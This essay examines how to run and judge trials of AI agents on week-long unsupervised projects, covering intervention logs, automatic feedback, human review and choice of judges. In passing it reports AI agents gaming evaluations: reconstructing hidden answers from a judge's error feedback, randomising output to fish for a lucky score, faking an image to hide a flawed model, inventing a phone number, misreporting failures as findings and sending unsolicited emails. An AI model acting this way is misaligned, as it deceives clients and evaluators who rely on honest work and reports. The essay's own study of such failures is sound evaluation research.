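In the main run, the agent spent 45 minutes building an app for breathing exercises, publishing the privacy policy, completing the forms and submitting the app. It then checked for Apple's decision every five minutes during the ten-day wait for approval, which accounted for nearly all of the roughly $1,000 bill. People intervened five times, and Kapoor and colleagues considered only one intervention avoidable.

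| What people did | How Kapoor and colleagues classed it | Ruling under the rules above |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a two-factor prompt that Apple prevents software from clicking | Required by Apple | Continue |
| Logged in to the Apple developer account when the agent asked | Required by Apple | Continue |
| Approved the app's release | Required by Apple | Continue, if the approver cannot ask for changes |
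| Restarted OpenClaw after its background process crashed | Fault in the infrastructure | Fail |
| Advised the agent when it could not find its credentials | Avoidable, a limitation of the agent | Fail |

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that classing the crash as an infrastructure fault was a judgment call. The choice makes sense for their purpose, since a crashed process is no evidence of what the model can do. But a client who came back after ten days to find that the agent had stopped on the second would not care which component had failed.

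The avoidable intervention happened because the agent could not find credentials that the team had already given it. When it asked for help, a team member suggested reusing them and completing the two-factor login. The agent did not try to log in, but it searched its memory and found a key in a hidden folder that let it keep checking the app's status. Kapoor and colleagues see this as a memory problem rather than a capability gap, because the agent recovered once prompted. But remembering information from earlier in the week is part of the capability that a week-long project requires. Nobody knows whether the agent would have searched again without the advice, even though it did not follow that advice exactly.

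No one noticed at the time that the agent had also invented a phone number for Apple's form, using a range reserved for fiction. The team may have encouraged this by telling the agent that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. Any trial that counts interventions creates the same incentive. The brief should therefore say that asking for the client's own details carries no penalty, and the judges should treat invented facts as defects in the work.

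The approved app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and its store listing contained a screenshot with obvious formatting errors. The team counted Apple's approval as success, but a paying client might well have rejected the app. Because Apple raised no objections, the experiment could not show how the agent would have responded to criticism.

This attempt would have failed under the rules of a trial, and a breathing app would probably take a developer much less than a week anyway. The experiment itself was not a failure, because Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know the most an agent could do if people removed incidental obstacles. They concluded that the agent had come very close to doing the whole job by itself, and the record supports that.

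They also make six recommendations for experiments of this kind:

1. State which capability the experiment measures and what would follow from a success.
2. Allow people to help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they do so.
3. Analyse the agent's logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the agent automatically while it works.
5. Do dry runs first.
6. Report the cost along with the result.

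A trial of unsupervised work can adopt all of these except the permission to help the agent in the second. Kapoor and colleagues themselves warn that help blurs the line between what the agent achieved and what people contributed. That may be acceptable for a claim about the best an agent can do, but it invalidates a claim that the agent needs no help.

### What the record must contain

The intervention log lists everything people do between the brief and delivery, with the time, the person's name and the exact words of any message. An entry might read: "Day 3, 14:05, agent requests login code. 14:11, operator B enters code. No message sent." It should also show who looked at the unfinished work, even if they did nothing, because people who have seen a run going badly may be quicker to find a technical reason for restarting it. Operators forget things, so all access to the agent should go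 through a single program that writes the entries automatically. Outsiders can then check for omissions by looking in the agent's own log for messages from people that are missing from the intervention log.

The operators should not know what a good answer looks like. Someone who knows that the donors left because of a pricing error may be tempted to step in when the agent spends three days studying the newsletter. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the authors who knew the answers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and graded the finished papers. The separation was incomplete because Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team running the experiment, had also co-written one of the two papers.

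The agent's complete log should include each command, each result and whatever reasoning the developer makes available. Reading the log is the only way to discover something like the invented phone number, which the team found in a later review. Logs of long runs can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so no single team can be sure of finding every problem. Kapoor and colleagues released their logs so that others could look too. Releasing logs is harder when a project is confidential. Kirgis and colleagues held back the detailed logs of one run because it was based on a paper that was still unpublished. In such cases the experimenters can publish a hash of the log immediately, let independent auditors read the log in confidence, and release it when the secrecy ends.

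Reading the log after a run can't prevent harm during it. In AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend having a second agent watch the first and flag anything unusual. In a trial, this monitor should be able to stop the run but not to message the agent. A warning such as "this email looks like spam" would protect the public but also help the agent do better work. The same restriction applies to human monitors. Kapoor and colleagues checked on their agent once a day, partly in case it had silently stalled. In a trial, an operator who finds a stalled agent has to leave it alone.

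### Is automatic feedback a form of help?

People can help an agent a great deal without intervening during its run. The 134 tasks in *EdgeBench*, from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, give agents constant feedback for at least 12 hours. The tasks include software, mathematical proofs and professional reports. Human experts need an estimated 57 hours per task on average, and up to 320, so many of the tasks are probably week-long.

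The agent can get feedback by running its own tests as often as it likes, or by submitting its work to a judge, a separate program with hidden test cases or marking criteria. The judge returns a score, a verdict or a list of problems, and the agent can then try again. In one task, an agent running on GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours. Only 27 of them improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point, but together they helped to raise it from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100. The biggest jump came after the judge's breakdown of the score showed that one part, the speed and separation of the two black holes, was lowering the total. The agent concentrated on that part and raised that part's score from 64 to 89 in about an hour, with the help of feedback that the physicists who did the original analysis didn't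 have.

Automatic feedback doesn't count as an intervention, but each reply from the judge can reveal a little of the answers that people prepared for it. While developing the tasks, Zhu and colleagues found an agent that had exploited this. It was supposed to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder, and the judge reported how far each prediction was from the true value. If the agent guesses 10 and the error is 3, the answer must be 7 or 13, and one more guess is enough to tell which. With more than 400 submissions, the agent reconstructed the hidden values, put them in a table and got a perfect score of 1.000. The best submission that used physics scored 0.165. The team revised or dropped the tasks affected by such tricks, made the feedback less detailed where it could reveal answers, and limited how often agents could submit.

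Zhu and colleagues defend feedback as realistic, since professionals also learn from failed tests, reviewers and clients. That is true of many jobs, and an agent should have every tool a professional would have, including compilers, simulators and tests of its own. But feedback based on the criteria for judging the final work can give an agent help it would not have when working alone. If the job is to make a program faster, anyone can measure the speed, so the agent could get this feedback itself. An open-ended project has no such measure, so a judge that marks drafts of a market report is standing in for the client, and its comments work like checkpoints. Some professional tasks in *EdgeBench* deliberately imitate several rounds of client review. Success on those would show that an agent can improve a report when it is told what is wrong, which is easier than getting it right alone.

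How much the feedback helps probably depends on whether it is based on the correct answer. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could get reviews from other AI models, which had no access to the original papers. These models raised many of the objections that the human judges later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but general criticism evidently helped these agents less than a detailed score helped the agent analysing gravitational waves.

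A report on a trial should therefore disclose:

- who wrote the tests or marking criteria, and whether they did so for this project
- what each reply contained, from a bare pass or fail to a score for every part
- how many times the agent submitted work, and what limits applied
- whether the same tests later decided if the work was acceptable
- how the delivered version was chosen
- which automatic reminders and restarts kept the agent working

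*EdgeBench* reports the best score so far, but a client receives one piece of work, so the choice of version matters. In an early version of a task based on the game NetHack, an agent deliberately made its results more random to improve its chances of a lucky score. Its best result in 311 submissions was 1,501 points, and its average was 484.

Reminders and restarts should be listed too, because they can change the result. The standard *EdgeBench* scaffold stops agents from quitting early and restarts them after a crash. On 14 tasks, Zhu and colleagues also tried a scaffold that had the agent set itself a goal and keep it active until the work passed a check. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 26.1 to 31.8, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 42.6 to 43.1. Such a scaffold is legitimate as long as the experimenters describe it alongside the result.

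## Why work with human checkpoints does not count

An agent's success on a project with human checkpoints doesn't show that it would have succeeded alone. A person who looks at the agent's work every evening and says only "fine" or "do it again" adds no code, text or design, but can raise the share of successful projects from a third to four-fifths without any change to the agent.

### Five stages at 80%

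Suppose building a website takes five one-day stages, from research to final testing. The agent has an 80% chance of getting each stage right, and one bad stage ruins the project. If the stages are independent, the agent's chance of finishing the project alone is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

Now suppose a reviewer catches every failed stage and lets the agent retry it once. A stage then goes wrong only if both tries fail, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. This raises the success rate to 96% per stage and 0.96⁵, or 82%, for the whole project. On average, the agent has to redo only one stage per project.

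Weak agents gain even more from review. An agent that gets each stage right half the time would finish 3% of projects alone. With the same reviewer and up to three retries per stage, it would finish 72%. Anyone who saw only the supervised results would think this agent was nearly as good as the first one, which is ten times as likely to finish a project by itself.

### When reviewers miss errors and agents repeat them

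Real reviewers miss some failures, and an agent that has misread the brief once may well misread it the same way again. Let *p* be the agent's chance of getting a stage right the first time, *c* the share of failures that the reviewer catches, and *r* the chance that a retry works. The chance that the stage ends well is

$$q = p + (1-p)\,c\,r$$

and the project succeeds with probability *q*⁵. The table keeps *p* at 80%.

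| Failures the reviewer catches | Retries that work | Success per stage | Success per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | | 80% | 33% |
| 100% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| 70% | 80% | 91% | 63% |
| 50% | 80% | 88% | 53% |
| 100% | 40% | 88% | 53% |
| 50% | 40% | 84% | 42% |
| 100% | 95% | 99% | 95% |

An agent that tends to repeat its mistakes gains less from a retry, as in the two rows at 40%. The last row is probably closer to ordinary supervision, because a reviewer who finds a fault usually explains it, which gives the retry a better chance than the first try had.

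Reviewers can miss failures because checking the work takes separate skills. The Remote Labor Index tried replacing its human evaluators with AI judges, and The Decoder reports that the judges' success rate for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high. The human evaluators had accepted about 6% of its projects, so the judges must have accepted nearly 18%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed, which a judge could discover only by opening the model. The judges still rejected most of the bad work, but GPT-5.5 failed so often that about two-thirds of the projects they approved were unacceptable.

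The table's figures also depend on failures being spread evenly over projects. In practice, some projects suit an agent and others don't. The next table shows three agents that each get 80% of stages right on average, with a reviewer who catches every failure and allows one retry per stage.

| How the failures are distributed | Projects finished alone | Projects finished with review |
|---|---|---|
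| Each stage fails independently | 33% | 82% |
| The agent fails every stage of one project in five, retries included, and no stage of the others | 80% | 80% |
| Every project has exactly one bad stage, and 80% of retries work | 0% | 80% |

A developer that reports its agent completes about 80% of projects when reviewed daily could have any of these three agents. The supervised rate is almost the same for all of them, so nobody can calculate the unsupervised rate from it.

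The unsupervised figures are also based on the assumption that agents never notice their own mistakes. Agents sometimes do, so the figures are too low. If the first agent caught 70% of its failed stages by itself and fixed them as often as in the third row of the first table, it would finish 63% of projects alone. This would count as the agent's own achievement, even if a second AI model in the scaffold did the checking, because a client could buy the whole system and leave it to work.

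### What the reviewer supplies

The reviewer in these calculations only detects errors, but that alone can decide whether a project succeeds. Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra allowed the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor could have quickly rescued the experiment by asking why a fifth of the answers were blank. In a supervised trial, the experiment would probably have been counted as a success with one small correction.

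Most supervisors also help to choose the direction of the work. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two open research questions without this help. Their essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the expert reviewers, but soon rejected them based on poor or synthetic data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. A supervisor could have told them on the second morning to try an idea on real data before dropping it. That advice takes seconds to write, but knowing which idea deserves it may take years of experience in the field.

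Someone also has to decide when the work is finished. Both agents stopped at a point when most supervisors would have told them to continue. They had hours left and had spent less than half of their budget for AI models, although they could see their spending and the team had encouraged them to use the money.

Two case studies can't show how often agents fail in these ways. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the agents'. But the early stopping and the abandoned ideas are recorded in the agents' logs, so those findings don't depend on the reviewers' preferences.

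OpenAI's researchers also think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One of them doubted that this advantage would last long. For now, the people supervising a project at OpenAI supply some of the judgment that an open-ended project is supposed to test in the AI.

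The records of supervised projects don't show whether the agent could have finished them alone. Once a reviewer corrects a mistake, the agent continues from the corrected version, so nobody finds out whether it would have noticed the mistake the next day or built another three days of work on it.

### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies use agents heavily in their own research, and some publish figures on how much of that work the agents do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that works under a person's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. This definition leaves out both difficult parts of the claim about week-long projects, which are handling open-ended tasks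 and working without human direction.

According to the same report, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That probably removed much of the open-ended work, since its outcome is the hardest to judge.

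OpenAI published a second report under the same main title in November. This one, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate on the longer tasks almost tripled in seven months. But it varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring may take a person hours but require few decisions, so success at it is weak evidence that an agent can complete open-ended projects.

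These figures are much closer to what a trial needs than a count of supervised successes, but the tasks take a person at most a day. If a week-long project consisted of five tasks from the second row and the agent's chances at each were independent, the agent would finish 0.5% of such projects. If it always either completed all five tasks or failed all five, it would finish 35%. The published rates cannot show where the actual rate falls between these two values, and later tasks in a real project may be harder because they build on earlier ones.

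The figures also come from ordinary use, in which researchers choose what to give the agents. OpenAI warns that these choices may have changed as the models improved. The figures would understate the agents' improvement if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail. Researchers also step in whenever they like, perhaps just before an agent would have corrected itself.

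Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. This figure is a share of the work, as rated by Anthropic's own models, rather than an acceptance rate. Calculating an acceptance rate would require a list of the projects Claude started, including the failures, and the result of each one without the supervisors' help.

A supervised agent can do a week's worth of some kinds of work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told MIT Technology Review that AI now finishes over a weekend experiments that used to take him a week of coding. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* quotes him as saying he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". The coding did take him a week, but he decides which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean.

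### Epoch's tests on its own office work

Epoch AI has tested what happens when nobody supplies that judgment. Its researchers gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from five areas of Epoch's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

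Hong and colleagues consider the task failed even at the leading models' average score of 65% on the marking scheme. If an employee had submitted any of these pieces of work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when it designed a graphic, but it crammed in so much information that readers would have struggled to find the point. Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple chart for the same task. An editor could probably have told Fable 5.1 what to cut, but the editor would then have been doing the part of the job that the model had failed to do.

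Such drafts can still be useful, because a colleague who can repair one in an hour may save most of a day, and the result may be as good as if the colleague had done everything. But someone has to check the whole draft, because nobody knows in advance which third of the criteria it fails.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Leaving out work that AI can already do makes the remaining tasks harder than Epoch's work as a whole. A similar exclusion had the same effect in the Remote Labor Index.

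*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others on real Epoch tasks, and still none met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch is one small research institute with demanding standards, and a firm that needs plainer charts might accept more of the models' work. But the tests show that even the best models can do most of a task and still leave a person with work to do before anyone can use the result.

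### Human professionals are supervised too

Hardly any professional works the way these rules require. Programmers have colleagues who review their code, designers show clients their drafts, and a junior researcher who talked to no one for a week would worry their supervisor. These reviews exist because people make mistakes and clients change their minds. A firm expects a freelancer to ask questions and respond to criticism, and it could reasonably expect the same of an agent. It seems unfair to disqualify an agent after one round of comments when a professional's work still counts as their own after three.

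Supervised agents also seem to be worth a great deal already. Researchers in OpenAI's November report said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. METR investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic and concluded, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase, but Naam points out that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to higher spending and other inputs. Even a modest contribution from AI would be valuable, and a company that benefits this much from supervised agents may not care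 whether they could manage alone.

Someone who claims that agents work unsupervised is promising that the client won't have to spend time checking their work. Success with human checkpoints can't support that promise, however profitable it is. The objection is still right that an agent shouldn't have to meet a standard that professionals never face, and that a client may sensibly buy a system that needs an hour of attention a day if the time it saves is worth more than the reviewer's time.

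A trial can meet the fairness objection by giving agents and professionals the same contact with the client. Both get the same brief and the same prepared answers to factual questions, and neither may show the client a draft before delivery. The professionals' acceptance rate is the standard for the agent. If clients accept only 60% of the professionals' work because it was done without the usual feedback, the agent needs only 60% to match them.

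Letting both groups have their usual reviews would be equally fair, but it would hide much of the difference between them. Suppose a professional gets each of the five stages right 95% of the time and the agent 80%, and the perfect reviewer allows each of them one retry per stage.

| Worker | Success without review | Success with review |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 77% | 99% |
| Agent | 33% | 82% |
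| Difference | 45 points | 17 points |

The professional needs a retry in about one project in four, while the agent needs one per project on average, so the agent gets more help from the reviewer even when both have equal access.

Some projects need a meeting halfway through, for example because the client can't choose between two styles before seeing them. Experimenters can put these projects in a separate group and specify the contact in the plan, perhaps as one half-hour review on the third day. The reviewer should comment in writing without knowing whether a person or an agent did the work. The report should list the comments that agents and professionals received, so that readers can tell a client's choice ("I prefer the blue version") from a correction ("your totals don't add up"). If the agent matches the professionals on these projects, it can replace a freelancer for a client willing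 to hold that meeting, but the result should not count towards the acceptance rate for unsupervised work.

Existing tests don't always give agents and professionals the same contact with the client. Agents in the Remote Labor Index work from the brief alone, since Scale Labs excludes projects that need client contact. But the professionals' work came from earlier jobs, and some of it may have been revised after a client's comments. In those cases, the index compares an agent's only delivery with a professional's second or third version, which would make the agent look worse than if both had the same contact.

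### What supervised results do establish

A supervised success shows that a person and an agent can complete the project together. To show that the agent helped, experimenters also need to know how well a similar person does without it. A senior programmer who corrects an agent every hour might have finished sooner alone.

The record can also show that the agent can do particular stages when it starts from sound work. This answers the claim that an agent could never write the database code or edit the video, but it doesn't show that the agent would have produced that sound work itself.

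Failure under supervision is more informative than success. If an agent can't finish a project even when a person points out its errors, it is unlikely to do better alone, unless the supervisor gave bad advice.

Developers could learn more from their supervised projects by counting the ones that needed no correction. Suppose a developer supervises 50 week-long projects. Reviewers approve every stage of 15 projects without comment, and clients accept 12 of those. The agent would probably have completed most of those 12 alone, so its unsupervised acceptance rate is likely to be around 24% or higher. It could be higher because the agent might have corrected some of its other mistakes by itself. It could also be a little lower because, without approval as a signal to stop working on a stage, the agent might have changed something that was already right. This estimate would help a developer decide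 whether an unsupervised trial is worth paying for. It would also be more useful to the public than a supervised success rate if the developer published it with the total number of projects.

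## Deciding whether a client would accept the work

Somebody has to decide whether the agent's work is good enough, and the choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of agent. On the Remote Labor Index, replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge raised GPT-5.5's success rate by almost 12 percentage points. When humans judged both models, the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored two points higher than GPT-5.5.

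The table lists the possible judges from weakest to strongest.

| Judge | What acceptance shows | What the judge can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | The work does what the tests check | Anything nobody wrote a test for, such as clarity or usefulness |
| AI judge | The work looks right to a model that has read the brief | Faults that appear only when someone opens and uses the files |
| Hired experts | The work meets the standards of the trade | What this particular client needed |
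| Paying client | Somebody thinks the work is worth the money | Faults that the client lacks the skill or time to find |
| Continued use months later | The work does its job in practice | Faults nobody has run into yet, and good work that the client dropped for other reasons |

A stronger judge can miss problems that a weaker one catches. For example, a client may love a website that fails a simple security test, so a good trial uses several judges.

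### Work that passes its tests

In open-source software, anyone can propose a change to a program (a pull request), and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. Their decision is similar to a client's, because they have to live with the code afterwards. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared the standard for merging with automatic tests on 18 real tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken maintainers 20 minutes to four hours, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, which came from the human solutions.

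The agent's code passed the tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge, including four that had passed every test. Of these four, one had a fault in its main function, three had poor documentation, and all lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for a whole task.

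That was a small study of a model that is now old, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. In a larger follow-up in March, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three projects review 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 changes by people, all of which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

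To allow for such inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even the corrected rates were 24 points below the test scores on average, and the maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because they had only one try, while human programmers usually revise their code after comments. Clearer instructions might also have prevented many complaints about style. The human versions changed only about 17 lines on average, so we can't tell from the study how large the gap would be for a week-long project.

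Experimenters can narrow the gap with better criteria, but writing them takes a lot of work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 programming tasks from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, largely on defining what they would require before merging a solution. Some criteria are blockers, which would stop a merge, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Other criteria concern quality. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the fault.

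Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score when the benchmark came out in June, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. In one task, it consistently failed a blocker because it printed the later lines of a warning with a different command, although users would see the same message. The maintainer had reason to object, since a future change to the warning function would miss those lines, but a client who only uses the program might not care. Criteria like this depend on what one expert considers essential, and they are even harder to write for an open-ended project such as a market report, because nobody can list in advance all the ways it might be useless.

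### An AI judge tuned on older models

The Remote Labor Index is expensive to score because people have to inspect each delivery, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to judge the work. The judge opens the professional's files and the tested agent's files in real applications, then decides whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. The team tuned the judge on the work of four older agents, adjusting a single threshold until its overall acceptance rate was close to the human evaluators'. They then tried it on two newer models.

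| Work judged | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older agents, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The close match in the first row says little about the judge's accuracy, because two judges can accept the same share of projects without accepting the same projects. It does limit how much bad work the judge let through. With a total of about 3%, it can't have accepted much more than 3% of the older agents' failures. For GPT-5.5, even if the judge accepted every good project, it must also have accepted

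$$\frac{17.9 - 6.25}{100 - 6.25} \approx 12\%$$

of the bad ones. The judge became at least three times as likely to pass a failure when the failures came from a better model.

According to the Center, this is because judging these projects is itself difficult agentic work. The judge has to use design and video software competently, which is among the things current agents do worst, so it has the same weaknesses as the agents it judges. The older agents' failures were probably easier to spot, because a judge could recognize many of them without knowing the field. Scale Labs reports that over a third of failed projects were incomplete, with missing files or videos that broke off early, and others contained corrupt or empty files.

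The AI critic in the new setup may have made things worse. It had already helped the newer agents remove many of the faults an AI notices, so the remaining faults would tend to be ones another AI judge also misses.

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is a perfect match). That makes it useful for tracking progress, but a claim about week-long projects needs the actual acceptance rate. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval did better, agreeing with experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, though OpenAI says it can't fully replace them.

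AI judges can also disagree widely. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, had six AI models review 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or better, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated 17% that highly, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rated 7%. An experimenter who picked the judge after seeing the work could get a very high or very low acceptance rate, so the plan has to specify the judge in advance.

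### Expert judges

Human experts can use the software and understand the work, but they can be inconsistent. Scale Labs reports that the three evaluators of each project in the Remote Labor Index agree 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of consistency because almost all the work at launch was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time, nearly always because both rejected the work. Experimenters should report how often evaluators agree on the work that at least one of them accepted.

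In a method they call shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues had agents try to answer the research questions of unpublished papers. They chose the best-informed judges they could find, the researchers who wrote those papers. These researchers had spent months on the same questions, so they could tell whether the agents had made progress.

The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers. This removes prejudice against AI work, but the reviewers are often not specialists in the question and have only a few hours. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers independently. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of those accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

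Judges rejected the agents' papers in both shadow evaluations. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the first 2 points out of 6 ("Reject") and called its methods "bizarre". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the second 1 point ("Strong Reject"). After finding that a few signals from inside an AI model didn't work, the agent had concluded that no such signal could, which Nguyen called "highly non-scientific". Each judge found the paper they reviewed hard to read but saw some minor findings of interest in it. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review because they exceeded its page limit.

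Prejudice against AI work is unlikely to have decided the outcome, because the scores were far from the borderline and the agents' own AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they published the reviews so that others can check for bias. When they repeated the second project with a different scaffold and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the agent failed in much the same ways.

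A bigger weakness is that the judges had no good papers for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues note that their AI reviewers may have recognised poor work or may reject everything, and two bad papers aren't enough to tell which. In a larger trial, a researcher who is new to the question could answer it under the same limits as the agent, and the original authors could judge both papers without being told who wrote them. If they accepted the researcher's paper and rejected the agent's, prejudice against AI would be a much less likely explanation for the rejection.

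### Accepted work that doesn't do its job

A client with money at stake has good reason to check the work closely, but may still be unable to find its faults. Apple, a gatekeeper rather than a client, approved an agent's app whose sound switch did nothing. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 changes that agents wrote to speed up open-source programs. In one, an agent reported cutting a calendar function's running time from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged the change 1.1 hours after the agent proposed it, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

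Qi and colleagues ran 30 of the merged changes themselves. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did with inputs that no test covered. The sample was not random, because the team chose changes that came with altered tests. Still, at least 12 of these 30 merges should not be counted as successes.

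Maintainers' familiarity with an agent may explain some of this. They accepted 31% to 37% of the changes from agents with little or no record of success in a project, and 70% from those with a good record. It is reasonable to trust a worker who has done well before, but a client who does so may stop checking the work, so the result of a trial should not depend on that trust.

Continued use reveals some faults that a quick acceptance misses. If a shop still uses its stock-control program after six months of sales, the program has worked under conditions that nobody thought to test. But a client may also keep a market report with a serious error in it because no one has looked at the figures again, and a shop that closes will stop using an excellent program. The later check therefore needs someone to inspect the work as well as ask whether the client still uses it, and it should cover the professionals'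 work too. This check delays the final result by months, by which time developers may have released better models.

### Lenient clients and clients who reject AI work

Comparing the agent with professionals doesn't correct for a bad judge. Let *a* be the share of a worker's deliveries that really are acceptable, *s* the chance that the judge accepts a good delivery, and *f* the chance that the judge accepts a bad one. The acceptance rate that the trial records is

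$$A = a\,s + (1-a)\,f$$

The next table shows an agent that does acceptable work 20% of the time and a professional who does so 90% of the time.

| Judge | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | Agent's rate | Professional's rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 5% | 23% | 86% | 63 points |
| Lenient | 100% | 60% | 68% | 96% | 28 points |
| Harsh | 30% | 0% | 6% | 27% | 21 points |

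A lenient judge and a harsh judge both make the gap between the agent and the professional look smaller. With the lenient judge, the agent also appears to succeed more than half the time.

Experimenters can measure *s* and *f* by including some deliveries whose quality they already know. METR's 47 merged changes served as known good work. For known bad work, FrontierCode's task writers imitated a lazy or dishonest programmer and tried to get a deliberately wrong solution past their own criteria. Experimenters need both kinds. METR's division by 68% is exact only if the maintainers never accepted bad work. If they accepted 10% of it, a recorded rate of 34% would mean that (34 − 10) / (68 − 10), or 41%, of the model's changes were good, instead of 50%.

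Some clients make the opposite mistake and mark work down because AI made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same paintings less when a label attributed them to AI, even when they said they couldn't tell such works from human ones. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. All six AI models that Leysen and colleagues tested as judges also gave the same papers lower ratings on average when the papers included a statement that AI had done all the work. The researchers found no clear penalty when the statement mentioned only help with writing, code or research.

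Real decisions show a similar pattern. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied 349,156 proposed changes to the files that configure servers and networks. The merge rate for openly AI-made changes was 8.4 percentage points lower than for human changes of the same type in the same project. When developers submitted an agent's work without disclosing it, maintainers accepted most types of change about as often as human work. Maintainers' prejudice against AI could explain the difference, but so could extra care by developers who put their own names on the work.

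Removing the labels doesn't stop clients from suspecting that a delivery was made by AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites a study in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Describing a profile as AI-written lowered trust only when readers believed that the set contained both human-written and AI-written profiles. Clients in a mixed trial would know that it includes both human and AI work, so they may look for signs of AI. The experimenters should ask clients to guess who made each delivery, but only after they have given their verdicts. If the guesses are mostly right, the clients weren't really blind. The experimenters can't use the guesses to correct the verdicts, though, since a client may have guessed "AI" because the work was poor.

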